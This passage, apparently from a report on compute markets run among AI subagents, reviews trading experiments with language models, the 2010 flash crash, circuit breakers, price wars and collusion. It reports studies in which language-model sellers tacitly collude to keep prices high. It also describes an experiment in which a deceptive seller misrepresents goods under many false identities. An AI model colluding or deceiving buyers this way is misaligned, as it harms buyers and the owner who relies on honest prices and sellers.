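| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8% → 3.5% | 5 → 6 | not given |
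| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% → 11.7% | 5.5 → 6.2 | 79% → 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 2.6 → 3.5 | 47% → 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% → 28.1% | 5.4 → 4.1 | 83% → 72% |

Only the smallest model moved steadily towards equilibrium, and its final price spread was about as wide as the human traders' spread in their first round. Gemini's markets captured less of the possible gain at the end than at the start.

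The models mostly improved on the best offer one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 usually refused to trade until the gap between the best bid and the best offer had almost closed, and many rounds ended before that happened. Gemini accepted gaps of about 50 cents, so it traded more often but at more scattered prices. GPT-5.4 mini fell between the two because its buyers made larger moves than its sellers.

Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds might have produced more trades, and they did not design the experiment to compare model sizes. The human figures come from a single session, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. Even so, slow trading would matter in a compute market, where processor time is lost if nobody buys it before its slot begins.

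Each agent was told to maximise profit but not how to weigh a better price against the risk of no trade, which may explain part of the result. An owner doesn't care which of its subagents profits, so it could tell them to accept any offer that leaves them a small gain. This would probably reduce missed trades, but it could also give compute to whichever subagent acted first instead of the one that values it most.

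### Smaller steps, smoothing and bundles

A smaller step is the simplest fix for overshooting. Cutting d from 1/8 to 1/32 raises the highest safe elasticity from 16 to 64. The price then adjusts more slowly to real changes, especially if the rule limits each rise to d, as Ethereum's does. Under that limit, doubling the price takes 6 rounds with the larger step and 23 with the smaller. An owner could also estimate the elasticity e from recent rounds and set d to about 1/e, which removes a small gap in one round if the estimate is right.

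Smoothing makes the price respond to a running average of excess demand instead of the latest figure. If the newest figure has weight k in that average, the stability condition changes from de < 2 to

de < 4/k − 2

With k = ½, the limit on de rises from 2 to 6. That would steady the market with 100 closely matched subagents, where de is 2.5, and small gaps would shrink by about 30 per cent per round. Halving the step instead would shrink them by 75 per cent per round. Smoothing is more useful when demand also varies at random, because the average filters out some of the noise. But smoothing makes Scarf's circling worse because each price reacts later, and the prices then spiral outward even if they change continuously.

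Subagents that learn can give less weight to older experience. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) cites earlier research that found this can prevent chaos under some conditions, but that complex behaviour persists when agents learn at different or self-adjusting rates.

When goods are complements, a different price-adjustment rule may make prices settle where smaller steps fail. In *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, Kumar and Shubik studied Scarf's market and a second one with several equilibria, and found that an equilibrium can be unstable under one rule and stable under another.

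Sometimes no set of separate prices can match supply with demand. Suppose there is one indivisible unit each of processor time, memory and bandwidth. The tester would pay 12 credits for processor time and memory together, the searcher 8 for memory and bandwidth, and the drafter 6 for bandwidth and processor time. Any two of these pairs overlap, so only one subagent can have what it needs. If the tester wins, nobody buys the bandwidth, and its price falls to zero. Memory must then cost at least 8 to keep the searcher from buying, and processor time at least 6 to keep the drafter from buying. The tester would have to pay 14 for a pair it values at 12. No prices would balance supply and demand with the searcher or the drafter winning either, so a market maker would keep changing the prices forever.

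Subagents can avoid this by bidding a single price for the whole bundle of resources they need. The tester's bid of 12 then beats the bids of 8 and 6, and under a second-price rule it pays 8. In Scarf's market, where the resources can be divided, each subagent could bid for half a unit of both resources it needs, and the three bundles would use up the supply exactly.

Some companies already run bundle auctions for their data centres. Choosing the winners is hard because the auctioneer has to find the most valuable set of bundles that fit together. With 20 bids there are about a million combinations, and each extra bid doubles the number. Holding an auction for every short slice of processor time could therefore use a lot of compute just to pick the winners.

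## The 2010 flash crash and whether it could happen in a compute market

A price that never settles shows up in an ordinary day's logs, so an owner has many chances to notice it. But a market can also work normally for months and then break down within minutes. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in four and a half minutes, with no news to explain it, and recovered most of the loss in the next 15 minutes. Programs made many of the trades in this "flash crash", so it is an obvious warning for an owner whose bidders are all programs.

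### The crash minute by minute

The US regulators of futures and shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash. They published their joint findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main passages.

The crash started in the market for E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Investors can use a single E-mini trade to bet on the whole share market or insure against a fall in it. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. No trader had changed its E-mini position by so much in a day that year. Liquidity, the amount traders can buy or sell at once without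 moving the price much, was already shrinking.

The selling was automated. Each minute, the program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the total number traded in the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means that many buyers are available, but volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold few contracts at a time, were among the first buyers. They soon resold, often to one another, and the regulators compared this to passing a hot potato. Each resale added to the trading volume, which raised the selling program's target for the next minute under the 9 per cent rule.

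A simplified calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. Let X be the number of contracts per minute that have nothing to do with the program, and suppose each contract the program sells changes hands n times within the minute. Then

new volume = X + 0.09 × n × old volume

If every contract goes straight to a buyer who keeps it, n is 1, and the program ends up selling about 0.1X per minute. If n is 6, it sells twice as fast. If n is 12 or more, each minute's sales add enough volume that the program sells more in the next minute, and the selling accelerates until something else stops it.

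By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders in the E-mini market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets for nearly the same thing, spread the fall to the share market. They bought cheap E-mini futures and sold either individual shares or SPY, a fund that follows the same index. This supported futures prices and pushed down share prices.

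At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, although the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

Many individual shares kept falling. Small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price drops to a set level, and there were very few buyers for them. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50, according to a report quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* explains that "stub quotes", placeholder bids far below the market price, let dealers buy shares for a penny if nobody else was bidding. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini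 was nearly back to where it had been before the drop.

### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade that identified the accounts on both sides. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. They classified the 16 most active of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

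Neither the high-frequency traders nor the market makers could have absorbed the selling. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Other traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, bought most of the difference.

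The high-frequency traders usually bought just before the price rose and sold just before it fell. Over the three days before the crash, they made 34 per cent of all purchases that accepted a waiting seller's price, but 58 per cent of the last such purchases before that price went up. The link between their holdings and the price did not change detectably as the market fell, but the market makers' behaviour changed.

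*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the published paper, concluded that the fast traders did not start the crash but made it worse. The published version stresses that they traded as usual. Both can be true, because the same behaviour does more damage in a thinner market. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts, roughly twice the buy orders left when trading stopped. A market of subagents could likewise break down without any subagent malfunctioning.

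### Rival explanations

The regulators' account starts with one large order. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, argue that the links between markets also failed. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that prices on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices drifted apart first were the first to crash. Without arbitrageurs, a seller can reach only the buyers in its own market. At the widest gap, E-minis were on sale for over 1 per cent less than buyers were offering for SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the mutual fund company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, though they call their evidence for the broken links only suggestive. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, also found that measures of how trading was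 split among exchanges help explain the extreme price moves.

Nanex, a market-data company, blamed floods of orders and late price reports for the crash. It also argued that the sell program had only waited for buyers to accept its price, so it could not have pushed the market down. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the mutual fund company's trading records, found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell immediately at whatever price is available.

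Nanex's point about late reports has more support. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades began arriving later and later around the time the crash started. Once they were 90 seconds late, the reporting system began to label them as delayed, and prices recovered immediately after. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw, or the rush of trading may have caused the delays. The researchers call this finding preliminary, and their main analysis supports the regulators.

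Another explanation for the crash involves Navinder Sarao, a London trader. CFTC (2015) accused him of contributing to the conditions behind it by "spoofing", which means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. His orders that day made up 20 to 29 per cent of all E-mini sell orders, according to Hedgeweek. The original investigators' chief economist at the time told Treasury & Risk (2015) that they had the full list of orders but did not look for spoofing. Sarao later admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May (CFTC, 2016).

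Sarao's admission does not establish how much of the fall he caused. Aldrich and colleagues found that sell orders as far above the market price as his had almost no effect on later prices. He also cancelled his orders at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, about a minute before the steepest fall began, though they could still have scared off some buyers earlier in the day.

The large order is the explanation of the crash with the strongest evidence, though broken links and late data could have made its effect worse. The owner of a compute market should therefore worry most about large orders placed regardless of price when few others are ready to trade.

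### Crashes too fast for people

Much smaller crashes happened almost every day. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 moves in US share prices from 2006 to 2011 that exceeded 0.8 per cent, took less than 1.5 seconds and included at least ten steps in the same direction. The statistical pattern of their sizes changed for moves shorter than about 650 milliseconds, roughly the time a chess grandmaster needs to notice a checkmate. The paper concludes that below this limit machines trade only with other machines.

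They attributed the events to crowding. In their model, each agent has a few strategies, which are rules for turning recent price moves into a decision to buy or sell. Very fast programs have to be simple and can look at only a few past moves, so there are few possible strategies and many agents end up with the same one. With 100 agents, two strategies each and 16 possible strategies, the model's price fluctuations have a standard deviation of at least 14.4 units. Doubling the number of agents doubles this to 28.8. With 1,024 possible strategies, the same doubling raises it only from about 9.5 to 12.7.

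Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed the rules of the share market instead. US rules protected the best price on each exchange, but only for the number of shares on offer at that price. A trader could comply by taking the best offers on every exchange, then sending a "sweep order" that accepted worse and worse prices on one exchange, even if others still had better prices. In October 2008, 58 trades, 57 of them marked as sweeps, cut the price of Goldman Sachs shares by 1.6 per cent in under 400 milliseconds.

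Golub and colleagues classified 5,140 of these events from four turbulent months:

| How the event began | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Sweep orders | 67.9% |
| Automatic routing between exchanges | 4.6% |
| Neither | 27.5% |

Johnson and colleagues had argued that a faulty rule about crashes could not be the cause, because sudden rises were as common as sudden falls. This objection does not apply to sweep orders, which traders use both to buy and to sell. The classification explains how a price moved so far, but not why a trader sent such a large order or why others sent theirs at the same moment. Crowded strategies could be one reason. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) still describes the causes as disputed and suggests that human traders may also play a part.

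A subagent could do the equivalent of a sweep order by sending one large request to a single pool of processors without checking prices elsewhere. An owner can prevent this by sending every request through one program that searches all the pools.

### Whether a compute market has the same ingredients

A breakdown like the 2010 flash crash needs agents that react to each other's signals, buyers or sellers that can withdraw, events too fast to supervise, and linked markets. An internal compute market can have all of these, but its owner can remove most of them. Researchers have seen a simulated crash among language-model sellers.

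Subagents react to each other wherever they can see a price or a status board, as the road and server experiments showed. Automatic retries can make the signal misleading, much as resold contracts inflated trading volume in 2010. Suppose that each round the searcher requests a quarter as many processor slots as all subagents requested in the previous round, while the other subagents together request 60. If the processors accept every request, the total settles at 80 per round, including 20 from the searcher.

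Then some processors fail, and the system rejects all of the searcher's requests. The searcher's software retries each request three times per round, so each one appears in the log four times. The logged total climbs from 80 to 140, 200 and 260, while the searcher's new requests rise from 20 to 35, 50 and 65. The searcher keeps asking for more because it counts its own failed requests as other subagents' demand. The owner can stop this by giving each request a unique ID and counting it once.

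An owner that supplies all the compute has no reason to withdraw it in a panic. Buyers can still leave together, for example if they all stop bidding at the same price. In a market for processor time, their exit lowers the price for the remaining buyers and at worst leaves processors idle.

Markets for half-finished work are more like the E-mini market. In Gemp and colleagues' chain of sales, a subagent whose buyers disappear has already used compute on a task it can no longer sell. Small balances limit how much work the other subagents can take on, just as limits on holdings kept the fast traders from absorbing the sell order. The owner can require subagents to keep bidding, but those without credits can't.

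Language models usually take seconds to choose a bid, which rules out crashes within milliseconds unless simpler programs do the bidding. If each round takes ten seconds, a five-minute breakdown lasts 30 rounds. A monitoring program has plenty of time to react to that, but a person who reads a daily summary might never learn that it happened. Similarly, Aldrich and colleagues note that opening and closing prices alone would give no hint of the chaos on 6 May.

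In Spawn, the markets for different machines were linked because tasks moved towards cheap machines, so a failure on one machine could send its bidders to the others. Markets for different resources are also linked when subagents need those resources together. A subagent that fails to get memory no longer needs the processor time it has reserved, and may try to sell it. A single auction for bundles removes this second link, because each subagent gets everything it needs or nothing.

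### Three objections and their limits

The mutual fund company could sell 75,000 contracts at once because contracts can be held over time. Compute cannot be stored, so no subagent can accumulate processor time and sell it all at once. This is a strong reason to doubt that a crash could happen in a market that sells only the next slice of time, but a weaker one if subagents can reserve future hours and resell them.

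Suppose the tester has reserved ten processor hours for tonight. Its job ends early, and it follows a rule to sell everything at once at any price. The searcher will pay 8 credits an hour for three hours, and the drafter will pay 3 credits an hour for two hours. A new subagent, the reviewer, would pay 9 credits an hour for seven hours, but it checks the market only every ten minutes. The price falls from 8 to 3, and five hours are left without a buyer. If another subagent has a rule to sell its own reservations when the price drops below 5, it puts them up for sale too, while there are still no buyers.

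When the reviewer arrives, it buys the five unsold hours. Two of the drafter's hours are worth 6 credits more per hour to the reviewer than to the drafter, so the hasty sale wastes 12 credits' worth of work unless the drafter resells them. If it does, the reviewer gets the hours, but the drafter profits just for being there first. Selling the ten hours in one auction after the reviewer's next check would have avoided both problems.

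**Credits carry no leverage.** Leverage means trading with borrowed money, and it can turn a falling price into a crash when lenders force borrowers to sell. Subagents that can spend only the credits they hold can't be forced to sell this way. But the regulators' explanation of the 2010 crash doesn't involve borrowing. The program sold because of its volume rule, and the fast traders sold to keep their holdings small. A deadline can put similar pressure on a subagent. If it has promised a result by six o'clock and still hasn't bought the compute at half past five, it may have to pay any price.

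The owner of an internal market can halt trading, which no single trader could do in 2010. This is the best protection such a market has, but it covers only what the owner controls. If the subagents also call an outside company's language model, those requests continue during a halt, and the company may start rejecting them. Automatic retries also pile up during the halt and can overload the market when it reopens.

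### Pausing the market

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far too quickly. The one that stopped the E-mini is called Stop Logic. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, it pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points, or roughly half a per cent. During the pause, traders can place, change and cancel orders, but no trades occur. The market then reopens with an auction that sets one starting price, so orders that arrive first have no advantage.

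The timing suggests that the pause worked. CME Group, which runs the exchange, noted in its testimony that E-minis and shares fell almost in step until the pause. The E-mini then stopped falling, while shares, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. This comparison is better evidence than the E-mini's recovery alone, but it comes from one event and from the company whose software it favours. Aldrich and colleagues add that the late trade reports got their warning label shortly after the pause, so the label may have brought buyers back. The pause may also have been necessary for the labelling to catch up.

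Pausing only part of a market can put more pressure on the rest. The Economist reported that when the New York Stock Exchange briefly stopped trading on 6 May, orders moved to the exchanges that were still open and added to the pressure there. The SEC later introduced circuit breakers that halt trading in a share on every exchange. Pausing one pool of processors could likewise overload the others. Suppose three pools each receive 40 requests per round and can serve 45. If the owner pauses one and its requests are split evenly between the other two, each of those receives 60.

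A compute market also needs a different trigger. Spawn's prices had a standard deviation of 13 per cent in a quiet test, so a limit of half a per cent would have paused trading constantly. The price in the three-bidder auction sometimes dropped from 8 credits to 3 when nothing was wrong. A limit wide enough to ignore such swings might miss a real breakdown. The owner could instead watch how many subagents are still bidding, since it sees every bid and knows who sent it. In 2010 the number of waiting buy orders fell by more than 99 per cent from the start of the day, which was a clear signal. Yueshen suggests watching price gaps between markets, which he thinks could give a few minutes' warning.

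Pausing the auctions in a compute market wastes processor time if the processors stop too, whereas a share can still be sold after a five-second pause. Suppose the owner sells time on 20 processors in one-minute slices and pauses the auctions for one slice. If the subagents that hold the processors keep working, the only loss is that some other subagents might have used that minute better. If the processors also stop, the owner loses 20 minutes of processor time that nobody can use later.

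Some tasks would lose much more. Spawn could not restart a stopped task, so one that stopped after 40 minutes would lose all 40. Language-model subagents can usually continue from their saved text, but the server has to process that text again if it has deleted its intermediate results. The owner should therefore pause the auctions and let running tasks continue at the price they paid before the trouble began.

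If 50 subagents each retry every five seconds during a one-minute pause, 600 requests may be waiting when the market reopens, even though the subagents need only 50 slots. The system should keep only the latest bid from each subagent and run a single auction on those bids. Reopening on a first-come basis would reward whichever subagent retried most often.

A pause gives buyers time to return but no reason to. The TRADE reported that the committee advising the regulators approved of the new circuit breakers but warned that they were not enough while traders had no incentive to provide liquidity. An owner can provide liquidity directly by keeping some processors in reserve for sudden demand or by offering to buy back unwanted reservations at a fixed low price. In the example with ten reserved hours, a standing offer of 5 credits an hour would have outbid the drafter, and the owner could have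 sold all seven remaining hours to the reviewer at up to 9 credits each. The offer needs a limit on quantity, or subagents will reserve hours they don't need whenever the market price is below 5 credits.

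## Undercutting, collusion and false identities among sellers

Subagents in an internal market also sell to one another. Suppose several testers offer test runs, and each run uses 5 credits' worth of compute. Undercutting becomes a failure when the testers push the price below 5 credits and lose credits on every sale. Collusion is the opposite failure, in which the testers keep the price well above the competitive level, with or without an agreement. A tester uses false identities if it sells under several names, so buyers think they are choosing between independent sellers.

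### A year of price competition

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market in which five firms run by a language model sold the same product for 365 days. Each firm started with $500. Every day it set a price, bought stock at $1 a unit, and paid $2 in overheads and a tax of 5 per cent of its cash. About 30 buyers arrived each day, and each looked at a few randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest. A firm whose cash fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market permanently.

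The results when each buyer compared three prices were:

| Model running the firms | Bankruptcy rate | Final average price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.67 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. Once most of them had gone, the survivor had no rivals and raised its price to more than three times cost. The GPT firms followed a similar pattern. The Sonnet firms settled on a price of about twice the unit cost without being told to, though their profits were thin.

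Karten and colleagues ran each setting with only three random seeds. That makes 15 firms per model, so the rates correspond to 13, 10 and 0 bankruptcies. Firms in the same market also tend to fail together, so the gap between Gemini and GPT could easily be chance, though the gap between Gemini and Sonnet is less likely to be.

### Price floors and price lists

To prevent the collapse, Karten and colleagues told some firms never to sell below cost, including overheads, and not to follow rivals' price cuts. These firms also reviewed their best past days before each decision. How much they helped depended on how many prices each buyer compared.

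The reason is probably the way sales are divided. If five firms charge five different prices, the shares of sales in the second column follow from the random sampling:

| Prices each buyer compares | Share of sales, from cheapest firm to dearest | Bankruptcy rate with price-holding firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.13 to 0.20 with three |
| 3 | 60%, 30%, 10%, 0%, 0% | above 0.80 with three (Gemini and GPT); 0.07 with five (Gemini) |
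| 5 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | above 0.65 for all three models, even with five |

A firm with no sales would use up its $500 in about 51 days, mostly through the tax on cash. A price floor protects the profit on each sale but doesn't bring in buyers. When buyers compare all five prices, the firm with the lowest floor can take every sale while the others run out of money, even if no firm sells below cost.

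An owner could cause the same collapse by giving every buyer a complete price list. But an idle language-model subagent uses almost no compute, so the owner has little reason to charge it overheads or tax its balance. Without those charges, a subagent could lose every sale for a month and remain available to buyers, though it could still go bankrupt by selling below the cost of its tokens.

Training made a model a more stable seller than instructions alone did. Karten and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, over 27 rounds of simulated markets. Its stability score, which combines firms' survival with steady prices, rose from 0.39 to 0.62 in markets of mixed difficulty. Prices stayed near $2, and the survival rate of competing firms that weren't told to hold prices rose from zero to 68 per cent. On a combined score for stability, fraud detection, survival and profit, the trained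 model scored 0.79, the highest of 20 models and ahead of Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60.

Those training markets lasted only 32 days. A firm that started with $500 and sold nothing would still have had money at the end, so training may have missed the slow failures that appear over a full year. The rivals were also fixed copies of the untrained model, so they could not adapt to the trained one.

### Why this is not a flash crash

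The collapse needs a different remedy from the flash crash of 2010, to which Karten and colleagues compare it. Buyers disappeared for only a few minutes in 2010, and the price recovered when they returned. In Agent Bazaar, sellers disappear permanently while buyers keep arriving all year, so the last remaining seller can charge whatever it likes.

Pausing this market would not help, because the firms would still owe their overheads. The owner would have to give the bankrupt sellers new credits or replace them. Either step would probably set off the same undercutting again unless the owner also changed the charges or how buyers choose.

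### Price wars that start again

Kephart, one of Spawn's designers, studied price wars among programs with colleagues at IBM in the late 1990s. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) describes a market of five sellers with no production costs. The most that each buyer will pay is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A quarter of the buyers check one price, a quarter compare two, and half compare all five. At random moments, each seller switches to the price that will earn it the most until a rival reacts.

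The cheapest seller gets 65 per cent of the buyers and the most expensive gets 5 per cent. At a price of p, a fraction 1 − p of buyers are willing to pay, so the cheapest seller earns 0.65p(1 − p) per buyer in the market. A seller that ignores the comparison shoppers can charge 0.5, the price a monopolist would choose, and earn 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0125. Undercutting earns more than this until the price falls to about 0.02. Then one seller raises its price to 0.5, the others undercut it, and prices start falling again.

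These sellers have no overheads and can't go bankrupt, so they can always raise their prices and start the cycle again. Buyers also gain less from the cycle than the term "price war" suggests, since each seller still earned 0.0337 on average, about two-thirds of the 0.05 it would earn in a cartel.

Sellers that knew nothing about their rivals did even better. They kept moving their price in one direction until profit fell, then reversed, and earned 0.0387 each. But a single seller that calculated its best price against four of these earned 0.0690, while they earned 0.0225, so every seller had a reason to switch to the method that caused the price wars. Among sellers that calculated their best price, the one that changed its price most often earned the most, which gave them all a reason to check prices constantly. In an internal market, that checking would use the owner's compute.

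Price wars can also leave useful work undone. In another of Kephart and colleagues' simulations, brokers could choose both their prices and which kinds of article to supply. They crowded into whichever kind was most profitable and neglected the less popular ones, so buyers were often worse off despite lower prices. If subagents could choose their work this way, they might all compete to sell tests while none wrote the notes for users.

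Kephart and colleagues found repeated price wars in a market where each seller offered a different level of quality, if buyers were sensitive enough to price. In one simulation, two high-quality sellers that had been undercutting only each other suddenly cut their prices and joined a price war between two lower-quality sellers.

Price wars are shorter when sellers consider future profit. Kephart and colleagues let two sellers learn by trial and error to value future as well as present profit. Their prices never fell below 0.44, and together they earned 97 per cent of a monopolist's profit, compared with 71 per cent for two short-sighted sellers.

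### When sellers stop undercutting

Economists speak of tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects a price cut to bring retaliation. Suppose a seller earns C per round while prices stay high, D in the one round when it undercuts, and N in every later round, after its rivals have cut their prices too. If it values profit in the next round at δ times profit now, holding the high price pays when

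C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) models a market of four sellers in which a seller earns 0.201 per round by colluding (C) and 0.082 by competing (N). The best undercut earns 0.355 in one round, so collusion lasts only if δ, the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit, is at least 0.56. A subagent that exists for only one short job has few future rounds in which to profit from collusion, so it has less reason to keep prices high.

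Language models sustain higher prices when they are more patient, much as the formula predicts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) told pairs of DeepSeek-R1 agents to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods. Two patient agents charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price, while two short-sighted agents charged almost exactly the competitive price. When a patient agent was paired with a short-sighted one, prices were 10 per cent above the competitive level.

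Three patient agents charged even more than two, but adding more sellers eventually broke up the collusion. Prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one did not help buyers, because the smaller one followed the larger one's price.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which the cheapest seller gets every buyer. When two models received a full record that included each other's prices, and set a new price every round, buyers kept only 15 per cent of the gains from trade. When the models received only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, prices fell close to cost and buyers kept 95 per cent.

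Further tests, in a market with differentiated products, suggested that prices rose mainly because of the information sellers had. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the rise, while changing the format of the models' answers made no difference. An owner that shows everyone the same price board therefore helps buyers push prices down by comparing them, but may also help sellers hold prices up.

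Hiding prices from sellers doesn't guarantee competition. In one run, a seller that couldn't see its rival's price learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices. Prices cycled repeatedly at levels well above cost, and this seller took 71 per cent of the profit in the last 100 rounds.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work by Fish and colleagues, who found that small changes to a prompt could substantially alter prices. Prices rose when the researchers inserted worries about price wars into the agents' written plans.

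These conditions don't fully explain why Gemini 3 Flash firms ruined one another in Agent Bazaar. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four sellers using the same model settled at the highest allowed price. The Agent Bazaar firms saw only their last three days of history, but Bichler and colleagues found that shortening a full history did not lower prices. Overheads, unsold stock and random demand are other possible causes, but neither experiment isolated their effects.

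### What high and low prices cost a single owner

Credits are only bookkeeping, so a bad price hurts an owner of both the buyers and the sellers only when it leads to the wrong amount of work. Suppose a test run uses 5 credits' worth of compute but sells for 3 to a subagent that values it at 4. The owner loses 1 credit's worth of value. If colluding testers charge 9 instead, a subagent that values the run at 7 doesn't buy it, and the owner misses a gain of 2.

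Selling at a low price is therefore harmless to the owner as long as the price is above cost, though it looks like poor business. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) had models compete for customers under rules that forbade bids below cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 78 per cent of the sales, but Claude Opus 4.6 earned more with 68 per cent because it charged more per sale. A single owner would care only which seller did the work better or used less compute.

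Lee's experiment makes it possible to compare the loss to the owner with the degree of collusion. Four sellers, each run by its provider's cheapest model, set prices for 200 rounds, with 20 runs for each mix of models. The unit cost was 1, the competitive price 1.33, and the price that maximised joint profit 2.05. In the table, the collusion index is 0 per cent at competitive profits and 100 per cent at the cartel's. The last column adds Lee's figures for buyers' gains and sellers' profits, and compares the total with the total at the competitive price:

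| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Total value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect cartel | 2.05 | 100% | 13% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 17% |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 10% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 33% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 3% |
| One of each, including GPT | 1.41 | 2% | 2% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 60% |

The market with GPT sellers was the most expensive for an owner. The sellers followed one another's prices up without settling, until many buyers gave up and the sellers' profits fell below the competitive level. The loss among the Gemini sellers was large because all of them stayed at their opening price of 3.00 in four of the 20 runs. An owner that monitors sellers' profits for signs of collusion would miss the GPT failure, so it should also track prices and the amount of unsold work.

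When the amount of work is fixed and only the seller varies, as in Bichler and colleagues' main market, high prices have no direct cost for an owner of both the buyers and the sellers. Outside customers in that market would lose most of their gains to high prices.

The mix of models matters too. Only 11 of Lee's 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, against 102 of 120 without them. Adding two Gemini sellers to two DeepSeek sellers raised the collusion index from 24 per cent, the figure for DeepSeek alone, to 73 per cent. The DeepSeek sellers then earned more than the Gemini sellers, because they charged slightly less and Gemini rarely responded. The subagent that keeps prices high may therefore not accumulate the most credits. However, Lee's estimates of how mixing changes collusion are uncertain, and most are not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

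### One seller under several names

Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. A seller can gain from using several names even when its work is good. If buyers check one of five sellers at random, each seller gets 20 per cent of them. A seller that adds two names then has three of the seven and gets 43 per cent of buyers.

Agent Bazaar includes a harsher version in which twelve seller identities offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and one deceptive seller controlled up to nine of those identities. It advertised poor cars as better ones and wrote in a different style under each name. Buyers rated their purchases, and each identity's reputation was the share of positive ratings among its last ten. When an identity's reputation fell below 0.3, the deceptive seller replaced that identity with a new one whose reputation started at 0.8.

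With three false identities, the deceptive seller took less than 5 per cent of revenue. With nine, it held three-quarters of the identities but took only 10 to 17 per cent of revenue, depending on the model that ran the buyers. The buyers therefore avoided most of the fraud, but their purchases also fell from about ten per round to six. Honest sellers had almost perfect reputations and the false identities scored 0.4 to 0.5, yet buyers did not use this difference consistently. These results come from three seeds per setting.

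Instructions to check each car's price, description and seller against one another cut the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30 per cent when there were six false identities. The 9B model detected 92 per cent of the false identities after training, up from 88 per cent before. It was very cautious, and during training it bought from honest sellers only 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

This failure can put bad work in a single owner's finished product, as well as send a few credits to the wrong subagents. The owner can prevent most of it by issuing one identity to each process and keeping that identity's record when the process restarts. Subagents that can start other subagents need more care, because each new subagent legitimately needs a new name. The owner could give it its parent's reputation until it has enough ratings of its own.

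Spawn ignores "friendly" bids when it sets the price, which deals with the honest case, where bidders declare that they belong together. When the tester, searcher and drafter bid 12, 8 and 3 credits for an hour, the tester normally pays 8. If the tester and searcher work for the same job and count as friendly, the tester pays 3. The job saves 5 credits, but the price no longer reflects the 8 credits' worth of work that the searcher could have done with the hour.

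The rule also depends on honest declarations, and Waldspurger and colleagues did not try to protect Spawn against agents that cheat deliberately. If the drafter came from a different job but all three bidders listed one another as friendly, they would form a buyers' cartel and the tester would get the hour for nothing.

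## Bids from subagents that misjudge their own ability

An honest subagent can mislead buyers if it misjudges its own ability. An auction reliably gives work to the right bidder only when each bidder knows roughly how likely it is to succeed and how much compute the work will take.

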